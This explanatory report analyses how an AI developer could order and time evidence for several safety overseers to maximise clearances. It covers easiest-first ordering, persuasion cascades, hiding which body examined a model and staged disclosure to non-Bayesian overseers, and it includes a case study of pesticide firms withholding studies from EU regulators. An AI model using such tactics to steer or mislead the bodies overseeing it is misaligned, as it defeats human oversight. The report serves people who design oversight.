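AI overseers often work under separate confidential agreements, so a developer may already be able to speak to each one privately. It could then approach them in any order and still get its 35 clearances, as long as neither body learns of the other's evidence before deciding. The order becomes valuable when overseers share evidence, as the British and American institutes have sometimes done. If they share it only after the first body has given its final verdict, the developer loses nothing.

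### Which overseer the developer would approach first

When each overseer either clears a model or refuses it, the developer's best order is to go first to the overseer closest to approving, then to the next closest, and so on. Closeness is the gap between an overseer's threshold and its current estimate. Khantadze and colleagues prove that this order reaches the first-best payoff if the overseers are aligned, meaning that good news for one is never bad news for another.

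When all the overseers ask the same question and share a prior, the body with the lowest threshold goes first. When their questions differ but are related, the body whose prior is closest to its threshold goes first. For example, a body with a threshold of 0.8 and a prior of 0.75 goes before one with a threshold of 0.6 and a prior of 0.5.

Real overseers are unlikely to share a prior. An institute that has just watched an earlier model misbehave will start out more doubtful than a regulator that has only read the developer's summary. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that when two people with different priors see the same result, you can calculate one person's posterior from the other's, using the same conversion for every test. This makes different priors less of a problem than they seem.

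This lets us put all the thresholds on one scale. Suppose the institute has a threshold of 0.6 and a prior of 0.3. Its odds must rise by a factor of 3.5 before it will clear the model. A regulator with a threshold of 0.8 and a prior of 0.6 needs its odds to rise by a factor of only 2.7. For a developer whose own prior is 0.5, these are equivalent to thresholds of about 0.78 and 0.73, so it would approach the regulator first even though the regulator's official threshold is higher. An overseer that ranks its peers by their published thresholds alone could therefore get the order wrong.

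The conversion requires everyone to agree on how the test works, which is a strong assumption for AI. If one overseer thinks unsafe models pass a test 10% of the time and another thinks they pass 50% of the time, a pass will shift their beliefs by very different amounts.

It also requires overseers to update by Bayes's rule. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that a sender can sometimes profit from staged disclosure to people who don't update this way, even where a single disclosure wouldn't benefit it. In one proof, the sender reveals the truth once in some cases and repeatedly in others. If an overseer moves only part of the way towards the truth each time it sees proof, a developer could report bad news once and good news five times, leaving the overseer nearly certain of the good news but only half convinced of the bad.

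### Choosing the next overseer after each result

So far, the developer has had to fix the order in advance. The second theorem in Khantadze and colleagues covers a developer that can wait for each result before deciding whom to ask next. In the two-state model, where the answer to each overseer's question is yes or no, such a developer always does as well as if it could speak to each overseer privately.

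The developer can use a method called the Pacman procedure. For each overseer, the developer works out the two beliefs at which it would most like that overseer to decide. For an unconvinced overseer that either clears or refuses, these beliefs are zero and the threshold for clearing. The developer then releases evidence in steps small enough that no overseer's belief jumps past either of its two points. As soon as an overseer reaches one of them, the developer asks for its verdict, then releases more evidence until each of the others has also decided at one of its own two points.

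This freedom adds nothing in the example with the lenient and strict bodies, because going to the lenient one first already reaches the limit. It does help with the two agencies that want opposite things. The developer publishes a result that puts one agency at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, then asks the one it has convinced first. It then has a one-in-four chance of persuading the other, so it averages 1.25 approvals instead of 1.156.

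Khantadze and colleagues point out that companies seeking approval in several countries often have to choose the order before they start collecting evidence. AI developers that deal with voluntary testers have more flexibility, since nothing obliges them to ask for an assessment by a set date. They also don't need to produce the evidence themselves, because the procedure works just as well if results arrive from outside and the developer only chooses when to ask each body. But developers can't always choose the order, as the White House showed when it asked to go before the UK institute.

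Treating safety as a yes-or-no question is a simplification. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has separate guidance on a developer's alignment, its control over its internal agents, and how far AI is speeding up its research. A model could look fine on one of these and bad on another. The easiest-first rule still holds if the overseers would all clear the same models given full information, and if each stricter overseer's conditions for clearing a model are a tighter version of the more lenient one's. Working in stages also still beats a single announcement. But the developer can no longer expect to do as well as it would in private, even if it chooses the next overseer after each result, so 1.458 is likely to overstate what it could achieve in practice.

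### Commitment to a test plan

As in the prosecutor's problem, these calculations also assume that the developer chooses its tests beforehand and publishes every result. In the example, it has to publish the second result even if the model fails.

Binding test plans are not yet normal in AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for developers to register the harms they will test for, their sampling strategy and their decision criteria before deciding on deployment, and notes that the field has no common standards of this kind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that records whether a public plan existed before the evaluation was built. A developer with such a plan could still choose afterwards which runs to report.

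In their policies, companies make stronger commitments to share test results than to have them checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one policy 90% for its commitments to share results with governments, the public and others, but 50% for replication, because the company doesn't require any third party to repeat its tests.

The best recent example of commitment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that companies' internal AI agents could operate outside their control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without needing their approval. METR says this gave it more editorial independence than it had in earlier work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators should always be guaranteed the right to publish without approval, and that developers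 should have only narrow rights to redact. But the four companies gave up their veto voluntarily, and nothing obliges them to do so again.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender that can't commit can do as well as one that can, provided that it can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has some way to punish it. In this model, the sender picks its experiments freely and can hide any result, and the receiver knows this. Refusing clearance is enough punishment for a developer that wants to be cleared whatever the truth. If the overseer refuses whenever the result it expects is missing, the developer gains nothing by hiding either a pass or a fail.

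As with silence in general, this works only if the overseer knows which result to expect and its refusal would harm the developer. A developer that fails to satisfy a voluntary tester may risk only bad publicity.

A lack of commitment can also make private conversations less useful to the developer. In *Going Public* (2026), a principal tries to sway a group that decides together, and its private messages are worthless because members have no reason to believe them. Public messages do at least as well, and sometimes better, because they are more credible. So the first-best payoff is a sensible upper limit only if overseers can trust what they hear in private.

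### When overseers decide together

The gain from order disappears if release requires every overseer's clearance and each overseer takes that into account. In the example, the five models that the lenient body clears and the strict body refuses would never reach the market. The developer would release 15 of the 24 models whatever order it approached the overseers in.

Khantadze and colleagues prove this for any number of overseers. An overseer that looks ahead knows that its clearance matters only if all the later overseers clear the model too. It therefore decides as though they already had, and later evidence can't make it regret a clearance that took effect.

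*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) also finds that the order doesn't matter, using a model that could describe a trade association seeking approval from several regulators. The association has the same chance of success in any order. If all the regulators are asking the same question, that chance equals its chance of persuading the strictest regulator alone.

The lenient regulators can then approve the project without examining the evidence themselves. This does not harm the joint decision, because the strictest regulator still has to be convinced by the evidence. But someone who counts the approvals would believe that several regulators had examined the project when only one had.

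No current rule requires every overseer to clear an AI model before its release. A developer can use one favourable verdict without waiting for the rest, so the version of the formal model that adds up clearances is more realistic, and the protection that unanimity would offer is missing.

Majority voting restores some of the gain. Khantadze and colleagues consider a sender who needs two votes from three voters, each with a prior of 0.5. The first two voters want the same thing and have thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. The third wants the opposite and has a threshold of 0.8. With a single announcement, the sender has to bring the first two to 0.8, which works with probability 5/8. In stages, it needs to bring the first voter only to 0.7, which works with probability 5/7. It then publishes a second result that brings either the second or the third voter to 0.8, which guarantees one more vote.

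The example depends on the third voter's opposite interests. If all three asked the same question and each voted as though its own vote decided the matter, the sender would always need a yes from someone with a threshold of 0.8, so its chance would be 5/8 in any order. Order may also give no advantage when a single approval is enough. In *Getting Permission*, Hu and Sobel study a manager who needs only one expert to support a project, and find that a well-designed sequence does no better than asking all the experts at once.

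Private evidence threatens a majority rule more than order does. Bardhi and Guo show that a sender can make approval practically certain if it needs less than unanimity, can speak to each voter privately, and can base what it tells each one on every voter's concerns. Suppose there are two regulators, and either can approve a project. The sender designs its evidence so that it nearly always points both regulators towards approval, whether or not the project is good. Very occasionally the evidence points only one of them towards approval, mostly when the project is good for both. Each regulator reasons that its vote matters only if the other refuses, and that in this rare case the project is probably good, so it approves. The sender can no longer guarantee approval if the evidence for each regulator can depend only on that regulator's own concerns.

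## Choosing the first overseer so that others follow

An overseer that can't see the evidence may have to rely on its peers' verdicts, while one that can see it can ignore them, as the strict body does when a lenient one goes first. A developer can exploit this reliance by first winning over a body whose approval will sway the rest, which starts a persuasion cascade. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, work out when this succeeds and which body to approach first.

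### Which judges examine the evidence

In their model, a sponsor wants a group to approve a project. The basic version has two members, and either can veto. A member gains G from the project if it suits that member and loses L if it doesn't. The sponsor has a detailed report. A member that receives the report can examine it at a cost c and learn for certain whether the project suits them. A member without the report can only refuse or approve without examining the evidence, which is called rubber-stamping.

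A model "suits" an AI overseer if it meets that overseer's own requirements, and c covers the staff and computing time needed for a proper evaluation.

If p is the probability that the project suits a member, rubber-stamping is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Examining is worth pG − c, because the member then approves only what suits it. Refusing is worth nothing. Comparing the three gives three thresholds:

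- Above c/G, examining is better than refusing.
- Above L/(G + L), rubber-stamping is better than refusing. This is the member's approval threshold.
- Above 1 − c/L, rubber-stamping is better than examining.

With a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They divide judges into four types, whose names Caillaud and Tirole adapted from a website that advises lobbyists:

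| Type | Starting probability | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-core opponent | Below 0.1 | Refuses | Refuses without reading it |
| Mellow opponent | 0.1 to 0.5 | Refuses | Examines it |
| Moderate ally | 0.5 to 0.9 | Approves | Examines it |
| Champion | Above 0.9 | Approves | Approves without reading it |

A developer that has to convince only one body should give the report only to a mellow opponent. A moderate ally would like to read the report but will approve the model without seeing it, so sharing it could only lose the developer an approval.

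### How one examination can win two approvals

Suppose the developer needs approval from two bodies, one friendly and one sceptical. The friendly body requires a model to withstand amateur attackers, and the sceptic requires it to withstand experts as well, so any model that meets the sceptic's standard also meets the friendly body's. The friendly body initially puts the chance that the model meets its standard at 0.6, and the sceptic puts the chance for its own standard at 0.4. Out of 100 such models, 60 would meet the friendly body's standard, and 40 of those would also meet the sceptic's.

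The developer wants as few examinations as possible, since each one might end in a refusal. Caillaud and Tirole's third proposition amounts to going down a list of plans, from the developer's favourite to its least favourite, and stopping at the first one that works:

1. **Nobody examines the model.** Approval would be certain, but the sceptic won't rubber-stamp at 0.4.
2. **Only the friendly body examines it.** This works if the friendly body is willing to do the work, which means starting between 0.1 and 0.9, and if its approval lifts the sceptic to at least 0.5. Here, the friendly body approves 60 models, of which 40 suit the sceptic. The sceptic's estimate rises to 40/60, or 0.67, so it rubber-stamps.
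3. **Only the sceptic examines it.** The sceptic has to start at 0.1 or above, and the friendly body has to be willing to follow its approval. Both bodies would approve 40 models.
4. **Both examine it.** This is worth the first examiner's effort only if the probability that the model suits both bodies is at least 0.1.

If none of these works, the developer can't get both approvals. In the example, it stops at the second plan and has a 0.6 chance of success, compared with 0.4 if the sceptic had examined the model.

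The sceptic would prefer to examine each model for itself. Per 100 models, it gains 40 and loses 20 by following the friendly body, a net gain of 20. By doing its own examinations, it would gain 40 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 30. But it can't do them without the developer's report, and following is still better than refusing every model. The cascade therefore depends on the developer's control of the report. A right to receive the report might not be enough to break that control because, as Caillaud and Tirole point out, a sponsor can explain the evidence carelessly or overload the reader with it.

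### Why a very friendly first reviewer is no use

If the friendly body starts at 0.85 instead of 0.6, its approval is less informative. It approves 85 of every 100 models, and only 40 of those suit the sceptic. The sceptic's estimate rises to just 0.47, so it won't rubber-stamp the model, and the developer has to let it do its own examination.

| Friendly body starts at | Sceptic's estimate after its approval | Who examines the model | Chance that both approve |
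|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | Friendly body | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | Friendly body | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | Friendly body | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | Sceptic | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | Sceptic | 0.4 |

The developer's best first reviewer starts at 0.8, which brings the sceptic exactly to its threshold (the paper's model assumes that ties go in the developer's favour). A slightly friendlier reviewer halves the chance of success. A body that starts at 0.95 is a champion, so it approves the AI model without examining it, and the sceptic learns nothing from its approval.

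A developer can hurt its own case by making a wrong approval less harmful to the friendly body. Suppose the friendly body starts at 0.6 and the developer promises it a quick withdrawal if anything goes wrong, which cuts the body's loss from a wrong approval from 1 to 0.2. Its third threshold then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which is below 0.6, so it becomes a champion and stops examining the model. The chance that both bodies approve falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

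The two bodies' requirements may overlap less than in the example. Caillaud and Tirole model partial overlap by supposing that the requirements are nested with probability ρ and unrelated otherwise. With starting points of 0.6 and 0.4, the cascade works if ρ is at least 0.375. It can't work if the requirements are unrelated, because one body's approval is then no evidence for the other. So common international standards, which would make verdicts easier to compare, would also make it easier to start a cascade.

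In a larger group, the developer looks for what the paper calls the informational pivot. This is the friendliest overseer that will still examine the report and whose approval will convince the last overseer the developer needs. Suppose five overseers with nested requirements start at 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and all must approve. The pivot is the overseer at 0.7, whose approval raises the last one from 0.4 to 0.57.

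The developer can do a little better by hiding which body examined the model. If it goes to the body at 0.7 a third of the time and to the one at 0.85 otherwise, and reveals only that the examiner approved, its chance of success is 0.8. This is the highest chance any plan can achieve, and it equals the most sceptical body's prior divided by its threshold. A prosecutor who designs the test faces the same limit.

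### Extra vetoes and side conversations

Adding an overseer with a veto can make approval more likely. On its own, the sceptic at 0.4 would examine the model and approve it with probability 0.4. Adding the friendly body at 0.6, with its own veto, raises the chance of approval to 0.6. An extra overseer can even help win over a hard-core opponent. A body that starts at 0.08 refuses everything when it decides alone, but if a body at 0.15 with nested requirements examines the model first, its approval lifts the opponent to 0.53. Adding the second body therefore raises the developer's chance of approval from zero to 0.15.

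Caillaud and Tirole prove only that a second veto *can* help a sponsor. If the second body started at 0.45 and its requirements were unrelated to the sceptic's, both bodies would have to examine the model, and the chance of approval would fall from 0.4 to 0.18.

The paper finds that a cascade can survive even if the judges talk to each other and can pass on the report. The sceptic's vote matters only when the friendly body approves, so the sceptic already assumes that approval when it decides. Once the friendly body knows that the model suits it, it has no reason to pass on a report that might lead the sceptic to refuse.

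Caillaud and Tirole call this result "fragile". The judges might settle into a different pattern, in which their conversations do matter. The result also assumes that an examination is conclusive. If it isn't, the friendly body might hand over the report to get a second opinion. AI evaluations are rarely conclusive, so this caveat probably matters most in practice. Government testers may also share findings because they have agreed to.

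The result also fails when the developer hides from the overseers who has examined the model. Suppose two overseers have identical requirements, and each initially puts the chance that the model meets them at 0.4. If they know which of them will examine the model, the chance of approval is 0.4. Now suppose the developer secretly gives the report to neither overseer half the time, and to each one a quarter of the time. Out of 100 models, both overseers approve 50 without examining them, and 20 of those meet their requirements. Each overseer examines another 25 and approves the 10 that meet its requirements, and the other overseer approves those 10 without examining them. Both overseers therefore approve 70 of the 100 models.

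So each body approves 60 models without examining them, and it is only just willing to do so because 30 of them are suitable. Both bodies approve 70 models in all, including 50 that neither has examined. They could prevent this by asking each other, before they vote, whether either had read the report. They could not do so under a confidentiality agreement that forbids an evaluator to say whether it has seen a model.

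Judges can also treat the missing report as a warning. In a version of the model where the sponsor knows more than the judges do, they may become suspicious of any sponsor that won't let both of them look, so the sponsor has to allow two examinations.

A developer may not lose influence when each overseer shares information with only some of the others. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give the example of a company that sends private reports to nine clients and needs five of them to adopt its software. Each client initially thinks the software is good with probability 1/3 and adopts it if the reports it sees raise that to at least 1/2. If the clients don't share their reports, the company succeeds with probability 14/15. If eight of them share in pairs, this falls to 8/9. But if the nine form a circle in which each sees both neighbours'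 reports, the probability is again 14/15, provided the company knows exactly who shares with whom. If everyone sees every report, it is 2/3.

### When a tougher first reviewer pays

A persuasion cascade works best when it starts with the friendliest reviewer whose approval the others would still believe. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, reach much the same conclusion about how a technology's owner chooses a certifier. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement carries more weight with users.

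*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models a technology's value to users as the sum of its known strength, its hidden quality and any concessions the owner makes, such as free patent licences. The certifier learns the hidden quality and weighs the owner's profit as well as the users' benefit.

Suppose a technology's hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and users adopt the technology only if they expect that quality to be at least 0.6. If a certifier endorses everything above 0.2, the technologies it endorses have an average quality of 0.6, so users follow it. The owner then has an 80% chance of endorsement. If a more lenient certifier endorses everything above 0.1, the average is only 0.55, and users ignore the endorsement. If the technology's known strengths are weaker, so that users need to expect a hidden quality of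 0.8, the owner needs a certifier that endorses only technologies above 0.6, or has to offer users concessions. In the full model, owners of weaker technologies do both.

Chiao and colleagues compared this with the rules of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations, mostly in information technology, telecoms and electronics. Organisations friendlier to technology owners required fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. The pattern fits the theory, though it doesn't show why any particular owner chose an organisation.

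The theory also assumes that owners can find a certifier at every level of friendliness. Chiao and colleagues show that the pattern can reverse when only a few certifiers are available, because the friendlier ones may have to demand larger concessions to be believed. This case may be more relevant to AI, which has few overseers.

Users in Lerner and Tirole's model have no private findings. *Sequential Decisions with Tests* (Gill and Sgroi, 2005) adds them, which gives the developer a reason to choose a tough test. The product first takes a public test, and then judges decide one by one. Each judge sees whether the product passed, what earlier judges decided and one private finding, but not the evidence behind the test result.

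Suppose each finding is right 70% of the time. The judges start with even odds and a threshold of 0.5, and a judge exactly at the threshold tosses a coin. The public test draws two findings. It passes the model if both are favourable and fails it if both are unfavourable. Tests differ only in how often they pass a model with one of each, and tougher tests pass it less often.

| First test | Chance that a safe model passes | Judges' estimate after a pass | Judges' estimate after a fail | Average share of a very long queue that clears a safe model |
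|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | 75% |
| Toughest: passes no mixed results | 49% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 81% |
| Mildly tough: passes 40% of them | 66% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 87% |
| Mildly easy: passes 60% of them | 74% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 66% |
| Easiest: passes all of them | 91% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 81% |

A judge whose estimate is above 0.7 clears the model even if its own finding is unfavourable, and one whose estimate is below 0.3 refuses even if its own finding is favourable. The mildly tough test suits the developer because a pass raises the estimate above 0.7 and starts a cascade of clearances, while a fail doesn't lower it below 0.3, so a favourable finding can still persuade each judge to clear the model. With the mildly easy test, a pass doesn't raise the estimate enough to start a cascade, and a fail starts a cascade of refusals.

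Gill and Sgroi prove that a developer with a safe model prefers any tough test to any easy one, and likes the mildest of the tough tests best. The toughest and easiest tests are equally good for the developer only when the queue of overseers is very long.

An overseer shouldn't take a developer's choice of a tough test as a sign of confidence, because a developer with an unsafe model would choose the same test to avoid giving itself away. An unsafe model passes the mildly tough test 26% of the time, and then every later overseer clears it too.

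Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, get a different answer when buyers decide simultaneously and the firm can change its price after the test. The firm always chooses either the toughest or the softest test available. For example, good products might pass the toughest test half the time and bad ones never, while good products might always pass the softest test and bad ones half the time.

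Suppose buyers' initial estimate of a product's quality is 0.3, they learn little for themselves, and they pay a price equal to their updated estimate. The seller of a good product can then expect a price of 0.59 with the toughest test and 0.46 with the softest. If the initial estimate is 0.7, the expected prices are 0.77 and 0.82. So when buyers know little, the toughest test is better for the seller if they doubt the product, and the softest is better if they already favour it. The softest is also better when buyers can judge quality well for themselves, because they will already think highly of a good product.

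The 2005 model better fits an overseer that gives a yes-or-no verdict based on a fixed standard, while the 2011 model may fit better when a developer can respond to a bad result by cutting its price or offering better terms.

### Whether later judges see the evidence or only the verdict

A first reviewer can be too friendly if later overseers see only its verdict. Its approval then has to persuade them, so the developer needs a reviewer that might have refused. In Khantadze and colleagues' model, the developer instead goes first to the overseer closest to approving. The advice differs mainly because every result in their model is public, so the first verdict doesn't have to persuade anyone and starting with a friendly reviewer does no harm.

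If the sceptic gets the report, choosing the right first reviewer no longer gives an advantage. After the friendly body's approval, the sceptic would be at 0.67, between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, so it would examine the model itself. The chance of both approving would be 0.4 whether the friendly body had started at 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95.

The developer's goal also differs between the two theories. In Khantadze and colleagues' theory, the developer usually counts each clearance separately, whereas in Caillaud and Tirole's it needs clearance from the whole group or a large enough majority. If the two clearances count separately, the developer in the example with starting points of 0.6 and 0.4 can let the friendly body clear the model without seeing the report and give the report only to the sceptic. This produces 1.4 clearances on average, compared with 1.2 from the cascade. The developer does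 better with the cascade only if it needs both clearances or values the sceptic's more than twice as much as the friendly body's.

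## Evidence that firms show different regulators different results

Outsiders can tell whether a company gave a result to one regulator and withheld it from another only by comparing the two regulators' files. AI overseers publish too little for this. Pesticide regulators publish much more, and two researchers at Stockholm University have used their records to count how often European authorities lacked a safety study that American ones had.

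Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that a company had sponsored a study in 2001 on whether one form of the weedkiller glyphosate harms the developing brain. The study found changes in the activity of young rats, but companies did not include it in the file they submitted to renew glyphosate's EU approval. Mie and Rudén (2023) then systematically checked other pesticides in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*.

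### Matching American and European files

A developmental neurotoxicity study tests whether a chemical disturbs brain development. The laboratory doses female rats daily through pregnancy and lactation, then examines the brains and behaviour of their young. EU law doesn't require this study for every pesticide, but a company that has run one for another country must report it or justify leaving it out, because its EU application has to include "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted".

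Mie and Rudén first listed the studies that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had received, using four published collections and a few other sources. They kept only full studies that followed an official test guideline. They dropped studies of a substance if it had no agricultural use, if no company had sought EU approval for it, or if its EU application was unavailable. This left 35 studies.

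For each study, the researchers checked the most recent EU summary dossier, in which companies set out their evidence. If the study wasn't there, they searched later assessment reports, expert-meeting records and hazard opinions to see when the authorities had learned of it. Nine of the 35 studies (26%) were missing from the dossiers, and the researchers found no justification for any of the omissions.

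| Substance | Study sponsor and year | How EU authorities learned of the study | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005 and 2007 | Austria asked for it between 2016 and 2018 | Stricter safety limits |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | The EU's food safety agency noticed the gap in 2017 | Contributed to loss of approval |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | Germany learned of it around 2017 | Contributed to a hazard classification |
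| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |
| Fluazinam | ISK, 2005 | Before the researchers reported it, by 2021 | Potential |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |
| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | From the researchers, 2022 | Potential |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer, 2004 | From the researchers, 2018 | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | From the researchers, 2022 | Unknown |

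Seven of the nine studies therefore had an actual or potential effect on regulation. "Potential" was deliberately defined broadly to include any study that could plausibly change a safety limit or support a hazard classification, so some of these studies may change nothing. For example, the European Chemicals Agency left the glyphosate study's findings out of its hazard assessment, noting that companies no longer sell the form of glyphosate the study tested.

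The 26% figure could understate withholding, because the method can't detect studies that a company kept from regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. If the 35 studies were a random sample from a larger set, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 42%. Companies may also omit this type of study more often than others, because the EU doesn't routinely require it. The figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what AI developers withhold, but it does show that large gaps can remain even when the law requires companies to report every study.

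### Abamectin

Syngenta commissioned a study of the insecticide abamectin in 2005. It repeated the study in 2007 because the first one's brain measurements were unreliable. The EU decided to approve abamectin in 2008 without seeing either study. Syngenta didn't submit them when it applied in 2013 to change the conditions of approval, and they were also missing in 2016, when five other companies applied to renew it.

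An international panel run by two United Nations agencies did use the rat study. In 2016, it set the acceptable daily intake at 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The EU's limit, which was based on a study in dogs, was 0.0025, two and a half times as high. In 2018, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compared the two limits in *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 50th Session* of the international committee on pesticide residues. EFSA noted that it had not reviewed the rat study, and said the study would be an appropriate basis for the EU's limit.

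Austria, which was leading the EU's assessment, had by then asked Syngenta for the data. EFSA concluded that even the lowest dose tested had reduced the young rats' weight and delayed sexual maturation in females, and it based new, lower limits on that dose. Alvarez, Arena and colleagues (2022) warned in *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance abamectin* that the permitted residues in food would need revising, because some crops might now pose an acute risk.

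The Commission renewed abamectin's approval in March 2023, but Mie and Rudén expected the new limits to restrict or end some uses, such as on apples. The missing study therefore changed the conditions of approval, about 18 years after the first version of the study.

### Ethoprophos

The case of ethoprophos, another insecticide, is less clear-cut. Bayer tested it in its own laboratory and completed the report in 2004. In January 2005, an evaluation for the EPA found that male pups were unusually active at every dose tested. Bayer's report had apparently not drawn that conclusion. An EU evaluation of the same study, dated April 2005, mentioned no behavioural effects in the young at any dose, and the EU approved ethoprophos on that basis in 2007.

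European authorities had therefore seen at least some account of the study the first time, but they seem to have lacked the American interpretation of it. Mie and Rudén could not establish when Bayer gave its summary to the EU, or when the company learned of the American findings.

Bayer sold ethoprophos to another company, AMVAC, in 2010, and AMVAC applied to renew the chemical's approval in 2016. AMVAC's dossier included the seven other studies of reproduction and development from the first application, but did not include this study. It also lacked studies of how the chemical affects a key enzyme in young animals, which the EPA had used in 2015 to set its own limits.

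EFSA noticed in 2017 that the neurotoxicity study was missing, and the researchers sent EFSA the American evaluation. EFSA adopted the finding of effects at every dose, and the EU ended the approval in 2019. The EU also cited a high risk to birds and soil organisms, and Bayer denies that its study contributed to the ban.

### The companies' defence

The companies say they followed the rules. Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* gives the fullest defence. Bayer says it applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, before it had finished the studies that American regulators wanted. It argues that the law at the time required it to pass on later results only if they suggested harm, and that these results added nothing that could have changed the assessment. It also says it gave AMVAC all the studies and told EU authorities that the fenamidone study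 existed.

Syngenta told a European Parliament hearing in July 2023 that it had not submitted its studies because they "were not mandatory" and contained no new information. An EFSA spokesperson had already contradicted this for abamectin, telling the Guardian that the studies "were used to derive health-based safety levels" (*Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, 2023).

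Bayer's point about timing could explain why a study finished in 2004 was missing from an application filed in 2002, but not why it was still missing from a renewal dossier in 2016. All nine studies date from 2007 or earlier, and seven of the nine dossiers date from 2016 or later. None of the companies told the Guardian that it had filed the justification the law requires for leaving out a study.

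Much of the disagreement is about who decides whether a result is relevant. The Commission's spokesperson said the duty in force since 2013 covers all available "adverse data". That is narrower than all studies, and a company may in good faith see nothing adverse in its own results. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's conclusions with the regulators' in six of the nine cases. In four, the regulators concluded that harm began at a lower dose than the laboratory had reported. In a fifth, the regulators agreed with the laboratory on the dose but identified a more serious effect.

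A result that looks unimportant alone can also matter in combination with others. When the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee assessed pymetrozine, it found several minor effects across three studies, including the missing one. It said that each effect alone would probably not have justified a hazard classification, but that together they did.

### Motive and order

The records don't show why the studies were missing. American regulators had asked for some of them, whereas the EU had no general requirement to run them, so a company could have filed each study only where a regulator had asked for it. Some studies may also be missing because companies sold products to one another. For abamectin, ethoprophos and fenamiphos, the company that sponsored the study did not apply for renewal. Mie and Rudén say they couldn't tell whether the sponsor had failed to pass the study on or the applicant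 had failed to submit it.

Commercial interest could also explain the missing studies, but the 26% figure doesn't show that companies held back bad news. The researchers didn't compare the results of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 that companies submitted. The fenamiphos study counts slightly against this explanation. AMVAC asked the EU to waive any requirement for a neurotoxicity study, even though one existed. When EFSA obtained the study, it found no developmental neurotoxicity apart from an enzyme change at the highest dose.

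Companies sometimes do report bad results to regulators. In January 2021, Bayer notified EFSA, the Commission and EU member states that TFA, a breakdown product of the weedkiller flurochloridone, had harmed the development of unborn rabbits. EFSA's *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance flurochloridone* (2026) left the finding out of its conclusion because follow-up studies were still under way.

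There is even less evidence that companies planned the order in which regulators saw the studies. The American authorities seem to have come first because they asked first. In a persuasion cascade, a developer wants later overseers to hear about an earlier approval, but with ethoprophos the first regulator's findings were unfavourable, so the seller stood to gain if the second never heard of them. An overseer that looks only for peers whose approval might sway it would overlook peers with unfavourable findings.

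### What the EU has done since

At the July 2023 hearing, the Commission's deputy director-general for health and food safety, Claire Bury, called the omissions "a breach of the legal obligations of those companies". EFSA's Bernhard Url called the companies' behaviour "unethical". But Bury said none of the studies would have been a "decisive factor" in a regulatory decision, according to the Guardian's *'Outrageous': MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023).

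That may be right about whether to approve a substance, although it is hard to be sure for ethoprophos. It applies less to the conditions of approval, as the new limits for abamectin show. Such findings can also contribute to a refusal. In January 2020 the Commission declined to renew another insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl, after an assessment raised concerns about brain development and possible genetic damage. The General Court dismissed the manufacturers' challenge, according to a Court of Justice of the EU press release.

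The Commission can't fine a pesticide company for withholding a study. Member states can, but at the time of the hearing none was known to have done so. In the United States, by contrast, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) some safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million.

PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, called for "a stiff fine" and for the suspension of the five substances that still had approval in *EU citizens are not protected against neurotoxic effects of pesticides*. It later went to court over abamectin, arguing, according to EU Law Live's *PAN Europe v Commission*, that the 15-year renewal violated the precautionary principle. The group therefore didn't ask the judges to decide whether withholding the study was unlawful.

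Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new studies before or when they start them, but this doesn't reveal older ones. Older studies will matter for a long time, because few active substances are new and companies rarely repeat existing studies for a renewal. When Mie and Rudén wrote, the EU had first approved only four of its 318 conventional active substances within the previous five years. EFSA staff have since helped to compile a database of developmental neurotoxicity studies, which Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues (2025) describe in *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies*.

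Renewals give authorities a chance to find old gaps in the data, as they did with abamectin and ethoprophos. In November 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that extending an approval beyond its expiry date is a provisional and exceptional step, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. The ruling should make renewals harder to delay. However, EFSA's *35th Pesticide Steering Network minutes* (2026) record questions from Germany about a proposed change to the law that would allow approvals of unlimited duration. That change would mean fewer renewals, and so fewer chances to find a missing study.

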